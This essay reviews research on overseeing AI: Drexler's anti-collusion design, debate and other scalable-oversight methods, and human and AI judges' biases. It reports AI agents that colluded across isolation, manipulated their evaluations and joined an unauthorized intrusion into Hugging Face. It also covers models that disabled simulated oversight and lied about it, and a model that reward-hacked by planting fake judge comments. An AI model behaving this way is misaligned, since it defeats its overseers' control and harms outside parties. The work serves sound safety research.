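Eric Drexler, a researcher on the future of technology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can prevent this. He would divide a large task among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and others to find problems in them. People would choose a plan with the help of AI advisers, specialized agents would carry it out in steps, and other systems would monitor the work and report to people. No single superintelligent agent would be in charge. Drexler thinks that even if the individual systems were untrustworthy, the right conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for them.

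| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot can succeed even if some refuse to join | A plot fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |

He adds that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. For instance, varied proposals and varied critics give better answers even if nobody is plotting.

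Suppose 20 critics examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 1%. If they are so similar that they all make the same decision, the chance is 80%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the critics being diverse, and the measurements of correlated errors cast doubt on that diversity, although critics that tend to make the same mistakes don't necessarily share a willingness to deceive.

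Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea of using AIs to check one another in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a few children who govern a city of sociopaths by keeping them divided and rewarding informers from a chest of treasure. This works only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. They argue that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude, and would have the strongest reason to do so when people were about to build an aligned superintelligence, because the misaligned AIs would never get another chance. They also see a dilemma in choosing the monitors, which must be smart enough to understand the other systems' tricks but not smart enough to be dangerous themselves.

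The two sides disagree about whether the conditions that prevent collusion would last. Drexler treats them as design choices and assumes developers can control what information each system receives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the systems to outgrow any such arrangement and doubt that people could get one right on the first attempt.

Each view has some evidence. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, collusion often died out when it could succeed only if most or all of the agents joined, which supports Drexler's point about plots that need everyone.

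Törnberg describes a much less encouraging incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other 500 or so did not join, but the intrusion went ahead without them.

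This shows that developers can be wrong about whether their systems can communicate, although it didn't test Drexler's design, because nobody had set the agents up as rival critics with opposed goals. Drexler gives good reasons to think that collusion isn't inevitable, but he doesn't show that developers could maintain the conditions that prevent it when the systems are much more capable than they are. His claim that collusion "can readily be avoided" now looks too confident.

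### Critics that a system can remove

Criticism does little good if its target can ignore it. A sufficiently capable AI might even be able to remove its overseers, as Mao removed Peng Dehuai. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The tests were fairly simple and artificial, and the instruction invited extreme behavior. They show that current models can do such things, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

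A system could also weaken its critics without intending to escape them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that AI systems may help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI. An error in the first system could then become an error in the check on its successors. A system redesigning itself for efficiency might also drop a slow critic whose objections were wrong eleven times out of twelve. That could seem sensible, but the system would lose the critic's correct objections too.

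Persuasion is another danger. In a courtroom or a scientific dispute, the two sides are usually about equally good at arguing, so the better evidence has a reasonable chance of winning. A superintelligence might win arguments with people even when it was wrong, and might sincerely believe what it said.

The proposals modeled on constitutions and markets all need something that no participant can overpower. Madison's branches of government could resist each other because none was vastly stronger than the rest. A fine doesn't deter an agent that can switch off the system that imposes it. Brin acknowledges that competition soon breaks down unless somebody makes and enforces the rules, and he imagines a very light-handed "overmind" doing this for AI. The overmind would need enough power to restrain the strongest competitor, so the other systems would depend on its goals being sound.

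### What AI critics can do that people can't

In some respects AI systems are much easier to correct than people. Developers can log every step that an agent writes down, while a scientist can't replay the reasoning behind a decision made ten years ago. They can ask the same reviewer for a second opinion after erasing its memory of the first. They can also run the same agents under different rules and compare the results, as Törnberg proposes, whereas nobody can rerun a country's history under a different constitution.

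Developers can also look inside a model. When Gorbett and colleagues used their classifiers in place of the models' stated answers, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the classifiers were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the stated answers.

They also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. Tests of this kind exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. They can't expose a shared error when both models are consistent, for example if both say that sixty-one is larger and deny that it is smaller.

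A single system might also criticize and correct its own reasoning. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through problems in something like a conversation between different perspectives that question and correct each other. Encouraging this conversation made the models more accurate on hard problems. The behavior appeared in training that rewarded only correct answers.

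Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that good reasoning is social even inside one mind. If so, a superintelligence could have some of the benefits of a society on its own. But something outside the model had to determine which answers were correct and should be rewarded. The internal debate resulted from this external checking and may not be able to replace it.

An external check is a test whose result doesn't come from the system being tested, so it matters where one system ends and another begins. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) consider a program in which one agent plans code, another writes it and a third reviews it. They argue that these agents don't form a society, because they share one goal and have no objectives of their own. On this view, the reviewer is part of the program, so its review isn't an external check on the program.

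That standard is too strict for many factual errors. A calculator has no objectives, but an accountant can use it to catch mistakes. For reliability, it matters more that the critic's mistakes have different causes from the system's, and that the system cannot change or overrule the critic. A critic trained on different data could work as an external check even if it ran on the same computer as the main system, as long as the main system could not modify it. A separate company's model would be a poor check if it had learned mostly from the main system's output.

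When an AI system's internal critics are trained together, on the same data and for the same reward, they can still catch slips in arithmetic or logic, because a second attempt may go differently from the first. But they are unlikely to catch a misconception in the shared data or notice that the reward was for the wrong thing. If the system can also retrain its critics, it may train away the objections it finds least convincing, including correct ones.

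### What this leaves for people

The comparison with human society gives a superintelligence good reason to want other minds around it, since they may notice errors that it would repeat however often it rechecked its own work. But on many factual questions an experiment or a proof checker could also catch those errors, so the comparison doesn't show that other minds are necessary. The case for them is strongest where no quick test exists, such as in judging whether a research program is worth pursuing or whether a plan overlooks some kind of harm.

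*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that today's oversight ultimately depends on human judgment, and that human reviewers are fast becoming its least reliable part. One possible response is to combine people with AI. People could still be valuable critics if they make different mistakes from the AI.

Gorbett and colleagues' formula shows when that could work. Suppose again that a system accepts 20% of false claims, and that an AI checker with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.36 leaves 9.8% of them undetected. A person who accepts 30% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the system's, would leave 7.8%, making the person a better check despite being less accurate. The AI checker becomes the better one if the person accepts more than about 39% of false claims, which could easily happen on subjects that people barely understand.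 An AI that was more accurate than the person, and whose errors were just as weakly correlated with the system's, would also be a better check.

It isn't certain that human errors are much less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the human range comes from other research. Also, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if they shared only their uncertainty.

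Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT appeared closely resembled those of the models across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that models learned some of their biases from human writing. If so, people would be poor at catching those errors. However, the human forecasters' combined predictions were much more accurate than any of the models', though the people could update theirs as events unfolded.

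The case for human checks is stronger when the question is what counts as an error. Scientists can appeal to nature and courts to the law, and a society of AI systems could also appeal to nature on factual questions. On questions of value, however, its members might all drift toward the same goal and approve of one another's decisions. More reviewers or better records would not reveal the drift if every reviewer judged by the new goal. Törnberg therefore wants people to keep authority over the goals of AI institutions and the risks they may take, while the agents decide how to do the work. He observes that experiments can show whether agents follow a given objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate.

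This supports a need for people to set the rules an AI system follows and to change them when they turn out badly. People wouldn't have to check every decision, roughly as legislators write and amend laws without hearing every case.

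## How a weaker overseer could check a stronger system

People who set the rules for a superintelligence would still need to check whether it was following them, even when they couldn't do its work themselves. Scalable oversight methods are meant to make that possible. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) says developers can use these methods either during training, to make honesty the system's best policy, or while the system is working, to catch false statements and harmful actions.

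A weaker overseer might be able to check a stronger system because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the example of a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. With 20 towns there may be as many as 61 quadrillion possible trips, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid one in every large network. But anyone can check a proposed trip by following 20 roads on a map.

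Checking an answer is no easier than solving the problem when the answer is only a yes or no. If a system's whole answer is that a network has no such round trip, the overseer has to solve the puzzle to check it. Leike and colleagues reply that the overseer can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. This works well for a "yes", because the trip itself is the explanation, but no known form of short proof works for every network without such a trip.

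### Splitting up the task

In *iterated amplification*, a person and an AI system build up to hard questions from easy ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. A person breaks a question into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
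4. The AI trains on many such results until it can answer similar questions directly, and the cycle starts again with a better AI.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. It can then help the person with slightly harder questions by answering the simple parts. Christiano and colleagues imagine a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. One copy of the AI might estimate costs, another forecast ridership, and a third look for risks. The person decides how to weigh these findings, and the AI is supposed to learn the person's values from those decisions. Christiano and colleagues say a human must take part to provide these values, because no outside measure defines a good answer.

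In their experiments, however, a simple program rather than a human split the tasks, which were five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In one puzzle, each of 64 items pointed to another, and the AI had to say where a chain of jumps would end. To find where 32 jumps lead, the program split the question into where the first 16 lead and where 16 more lead from there. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, and it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per puzzle, compared with tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the training works when somebody knows how to split the task, but the experiments didn't test whether people can split up something like a transit plan without losing what matters.

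### Splitting up the evaluation

Leike and colleagues proposed a related method, *recursive reward modeling*, in which people split up the judging instead of the work. A reward model is a program that learns from people's feedback to predict how they would rate an outcome, and an AI agent then trains to earn high ratings from it. Reward modeling fails when people can't rate the outcome, or can't do it often enough. Training an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, would require someone to read a whole novel for every rating.

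People could train an AI to write novels by first training simpler assistants whose work they can judge. One summarizes plots, another checks grammar, and a third traces how the characters develop. The assistants then help people rate whole novels, and those ratings are used to train the novel-writing AI. An agent trained this way can later help people judge harder tasks.

The assistants have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, the agent writing the novel may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggest training another agent to look for such omissions, but leave open whether mistakes grow from one generation of agents to the next or whether training can dampen them. People also do a smaller share of the judging at each stage and accept more without checking it. Since the assistants may be copies of the agent they are judging, they could easily share its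 blind spots.

### Critiques of critiques

Another approach is to have people judge criticism of an answer instead of the answer. If a critic says that line 40 of a long proof divides by zero, the next critic can start with line 40. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each level of criticism is easier than the one below it, so people could judge critiques of critiques to oversee work they can't follow.

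They tested this with 32 graduates on five kinds of exam question. In high-school mathematics, people were right 66% of the time when they answered alone, 83% when they critiqued two answers and 91% when they judged two critiques. But people at the higher levels could draw on more of other people's work. Compared with a vote among ordinary critics that took about the same total effort, judging critiques improved accuracy by between zero and four percentage points across the five kinds of question. A third level of criticism raised accuracy again in the two subjects tested, from 91% to 94% in mathematics and from 61% to 67% in English reading. Overseeing a stronger system would mean judging an AI's work, though, and when an AI wrote the answers and critiques for harder mathematics questions, people were two to five percentage points less accurate at the third level than at the second.

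### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and only one can win. In one example, the systems, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each side has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

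This can save a lot of work in checking a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims to have correctly calculated a pension fund's balance after 1,024 daily updates, and Bob has found a mistake in step 700. The judge has time to check only one step.

In each round, Alice states the balance halfway through the disputed steps, and Bob names the half that contains the error. Alice first gives the balance after step 512. Bob accepts it, so the error must be in steps 513 to 1,024. Alice then gives the balance after step 768, which Bob disputes, leaving steps 513 to 768. Bob accepts the balance after step 640, leaving steps 641 to 768. After ten rounds, only step 700 is left. Alice and Bob agree on the balance just before it and disagree on the balance just after it. The judge does the arithmetic for that step, and Alice loses.

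If Alice's figures had all been right, Bob could not have won, because whichever half he named, the debate would have ended at a step the judge found correct. A debate over a calculation with a million steps would take only 20 rounds.

Alice could also write out every step at once and let Bob point to a single mistake. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the judge then has to read. For a calculation made of 1,024 elementary logical operations, the judge needs only 13 bits, ten to learn which operation Bob means and three to check it. In theory, then, limited human reading time need not stop debate from working.

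### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If that power is two, a question twice as long takes four times the work. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

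A computer with little memory can run a very long calculation by reusing that memory. With 100 bits, it can pass through about 10³⁰ different states before it has to repeat one. No judge could follow a calculation that long, but halving would reduce it to a single step in 100 rounds. PSPACE also includes finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and checking that a road network has no round trip.

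A judge can decide a wider range of problems when the systems argue for more rounds. Working alone, it can decide only problems it can solve in polynomial time. If one system proposes answers, the judge can also decide problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a round trip that visits every city exactly once. Adding a second system that objects, then a reply, then another objection extends the range further. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the range reaches PSPACE.

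The judge in this theorem is an algorithm. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy for debates judged by people, not as a prediction about them. "Optimal play" is also a very strong condition, because neither side can ever miss a winning move, however much computation it takes to find.

The halving method also fails when chance is involved. Alice could claim that a simulation of 1,024 fair coin tosses came up heads every time. Heads is a possible result for any single toss, so the judge would find nothing wrong with the step Bob chose, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

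### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the pension debate by redoing the calculation and finding the mistake. Debate can fail when Bob knows that Alice's argument contains a flaw but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, and they ran into it in debates between people.

The 617-digit number RSA-2048 shows how someone can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice says that it is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above. Bob knows that one of these two claims is false, but he can't say which without information about the factors that nobody knows how to work out. If the range is split again, he faces the same problem.

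A judge can't simply side with whoever alleges a hidden flaw, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one side says is probably sound and the other says must contain an error. Barnes and Christiano concede that the judge could learn to recognize tricks like the one with RSA-2048, but they could construct arguments without such an obvious giveaway for every physics question they had been studying.

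Random checks reliably expose a false argument only if many of its steps are wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, a judge who checks 44 steps at random has a 4.4% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the same 44 checks have about a 99% chance of finding an error when it does fail. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

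This greatly weakens the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters have realistic limits on their computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a judge can check using random choices.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that part further. Bob's later estimates, and finally a human judgment about a small part, determine how far off he was. Alice gains in proportion to the error if she was right about its direction, and loses if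 she was wrong.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, all of them necessary, and one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that the argument fails, just as each of ten raffle tickets will probably lose although one must win. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, Bob will be off by at most one point. Alice therefore can't gain much by hiding flaws that she can't find either.

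Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing on average to any prover without vastly more computing power than the prover has, provided the claim is divided into only a few parts at a time. One factor in their bound on the estimator's work rises from 512 with three parts to about a billion with ten.

The method also assumes stability, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and each study has a 1% chance of error, there is at most a 4% chance that the majority verdict is wrong. But if an argument has 1,000 parts that must all be true, a 0.1% chance of error in each can make it certain that at least one is false.

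Without stability, Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting each part a little. The stability assumption therefore affects how useful the method is, but not its protection against false arguments. An honest Alice must also know the right answers to all the parts. An early version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and three outside researchers, who are now co-authors of the paper, found and fixed the error.

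### Partial knowledge and cautious defaults

Some newer proposals don't require anyone to confirm that an answer is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that a specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the correct one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is.

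In their scheme, each question has a list of possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the organizers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in that field is correct. Suppose there are four options, and the AI chooses the option that a specialist has ruled out 10% of the time. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out, so the AI's error rate must be about 30%. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option and *K* is the number of options, its estimated accuracy is

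(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

At 70% accuracy, about 386 of these rejections give as precise an estimate as 100 fully correct answers. The method can therefore measure a system that no single expert could grade. But it misses two-thirds of the individual mistakes in this example. It also assumes that the correct answer is on the list and that specialists are reliable within their own fields.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, deal with unsure overseers by adjusting how cautious an agent has to be. Several overseers, which may be small AI models or simple programs, score each action the agent is considering and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the default's, the larger its penalty. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

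usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ is the current level of caution. If deleting some old files has a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 4, and asking a person first has a usefulness of 2 and no penalty, the agent deletes the files when λ is below 2 and asks when it is above 2.

The caution level λ rises after every observed harm and falls slightly after every safe action. With a target of one harmful action in 20, one harm raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm then stays at or below the target, even if the situations the agent faces are chosen to cause trouble. The guarantee holds only if the default is safe and someone notices the harms. The method also reacts only after harm happens, which is reasonable for broken software but cannot prevent a first mistake that kills everyone.

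### What the methods take for granted

All these methods need reliable judgments about small questions, and in debate a high average accuracy is not enough. Suppose the judge in the pension debate would judge 1,023 of the 1,024 steps correctly but accept a particular mistake in the remaining one. A dishonest Alice can claim the final balance that follows from that mistake, give correct figures for every point before it and carry the mistake through every point after it. Bob correctly picks the half containing the mistake each time, which leads the debate to the one step the judge gets wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest panels of judges and better training, but these would help only if the judges didn't share the misconception. Irving also warns that systematic human bias could defeat the method however well the training went. He notes that many organizations plan to use scalable oversight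 on AI-run safety research, and that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

When developers train systems on these judgments, training also has to find the honest strategy, and a proof that honesty wins under ideal play doesn't guarantee that it will. Irving and colleagues describe how two debaters might both become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that either could then win by lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accepts that training can only get close to ideal play. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in prover–estimator debate and found that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information. Larger models might do better, since these had only about a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 rounds.

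*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules and tell the truth could still do harm by disclosing information they shouldn't. For example, a truthful argument about a bank's security might reveal how to break in.

Finally, the dispute has to end in something the judge can check. In the transit example, a debate about construction costs could be settled by a contractor's invoice, and one about crowding by a count of passengers. If the debate is about whether faster journeys are worth demolishing a neighborhood, Alice and Bob could agree on every invoice and passenger count and still disagree.

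## Tests of weaker overseers

To test an overseer, researchers need questions that they know the answers to but that the overseer can't reliably answer alone. Some researchers hide information from the overseer, such as the story that a question is about. Others recruit overseers who aren't experts in the subject, or have a smaller AI model judge a larger one. Hiding information is the least like overseeing a superintelligence, because a debater can close that gap by quoting the right paragraph. With a superintelligence, the overseer might see every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

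### Debates about hidden passages

Most early experiments on debate used questions about long passages. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate worked better than advice from a single expert. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge that year, debate did not consistently work better than having the judge answer without one.

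The single expert in these comparisons, called a consultant, had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant is a weak baseline, since a judge who always trusted one would score 50%. The result therefore mainly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is often wrong.

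Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend creates a different problem, because a judge can then score well without checking anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the AI says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of arithmetic problems, so this judge would be right on more than 90% of them.

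The benchmark therefore measures how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by lying. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it argues for the truth and 0.6 when it argues for a falsehood, the advantage of honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The advantage is zero for the judge who believes everything.

In a small test with 100 arithmetic problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, honesty had the largest advantage in debate. Its advantage was smaller when the judge talked with a consultant than when the judge answered alone, perhaps because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. The "lying" models had been told to defend a wrong answer, and a system that lied for its own reasons might do it better.

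### People judging subjects they don't know

Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial with judges who did not know the subject. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In one experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, a single copy defended a statement the researchers had assigned it, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

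This result favors debate, but more than half of the gain only brought the judges up to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and with roughly 100 people per experiment, that difference could be due to chance.

Combining the judges' answers improved accuracy. With votes weighted by confidence, groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, so their confidence was informative but too high.

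The experiments on critiques of critiques included a more direct test of people less skilled than the AI. Wen, Lou and colleagues chose mathematics and English questions on which the model Qwen2.5-72B did much better than their human judges. The judges then critiqued the model's answers or judged its critiques of its own answers.

| | Mathematics | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.8% | 34.4% |
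| The model alone | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| People critiquing the model's answers | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| People judging the model's critiques | 70.3% | 64.1% |

People who could solve fewer than half of the problems became about as accurate as the model, and sometimes more accurate. But each test had only 64 questions. Across all the comparisons, including those with a smaller model, people scored between one question worse and five or six questions better than the AI output they were judging.

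The choice of questions may also have made the method look better than it is. Wen, Lou and colleagues left out any question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because its answers to those didn't vary. A model with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, so the experiment excluded some of the errors where an overseer would be most useful.

### Trusting the machine too much

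An overseer who is able to find an error can still fail to look for it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found this bias even in people with no other task to distract them, and found that a heavier mental load made it worse.

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could then question an AI model that they knew to be right most of the time. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after consulting the model, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

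The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each person. People still ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (37.5%), but in 20 of those the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues found evidence of successful questioning or reasoning in only 40 cases, about 21% of the 192. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that people also did not accept about 18% of the model's correct answers.

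An overseer that caught 37.5% of harmful errors in the earlier example of 1,000 self-changes would raise the chance of a clean run from 37% to about 54%. That is useful, but far below the 90% that a more reliable check would achieve.

Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not clearly higher.

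The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Their final answers were 74% accurate, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to check. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help also scored 73%.

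Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened to participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. For example, someone who checks three true statements about contract law may become surer of a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

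Two of the ten people without AI help scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 other participants. Two more of the ten did worse than nearly everyone, so we can't conclude much from such a small group. But it would make sense for overseers to form their own view before they see the machine's.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a model did better than either alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working when the model knows everything its overseer knows.

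A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), described by Recchia and colleagues, found a similar result. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but do better when creating content. The pair usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. However, the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

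A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly everything, so the review gives a reason to expect that sharing its decisions with people would make those decisions worse on average. But average accuracy is a poor way to judge a safety check. Someone who needlessly delays ten good decisions but stops one disastrous one may be well worth having.

### AI models as overseers

Developers often use other AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several weaker models. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that could be due to chance), and fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add less.

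Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges and told some of the judges to start from a false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely as one in the majority to change its answer during discussion. Minority judges gave up a right answer in 25.8% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 17.7%. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer in 18.7% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 25.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

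Models have trouble correcting their own wrong answers for a similar reason. In the recursive-critique experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B pairs of its own earlier answers to compare. It reached the right conclusion 55.5% of the time when one of the answers was right, but 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Further rounds of critique barely raised that second figure, to 1.6% and 1.3%. These are small, old models, and newer ones may correct themselves much better.

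Criticism helps some AI judges but not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. A second copy of that model then criticized the answer or agreed with it, and the weaker model, acting as judge, decided whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and no model had to argue against its own assessment.

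Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether an answer was correct, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking. When one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked without a critic, reviewers found independent checking behind 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, the figure fell to between 16% and 31%. The judge had begun to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them, as a person with automation bias might. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest testing for both conditions before relying on an AI judge.

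Further rounds of argument added nothing to the benefit of the critic's first message. This is consistent with the theory that more rounds let a judge decide harder problems, because a single counterexample can be enough to show that a program is wrong.

### Learning to fool the judge

In all of these tests, the stronger system had no chance to learn from the judge's mistakes. It does have that chance in training, where it may learn to produce work that only looks right.

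Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models, each with 7 billion parameters, using automated imitations of human approval as the reward. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each computer program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although it was barely more accurate. The judges also accepted 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers about passages and 18 points more of the wrong programs.

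This result is now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim.

There is better evidence that a model can learn to fool an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge of whether its answers were correct. During training, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

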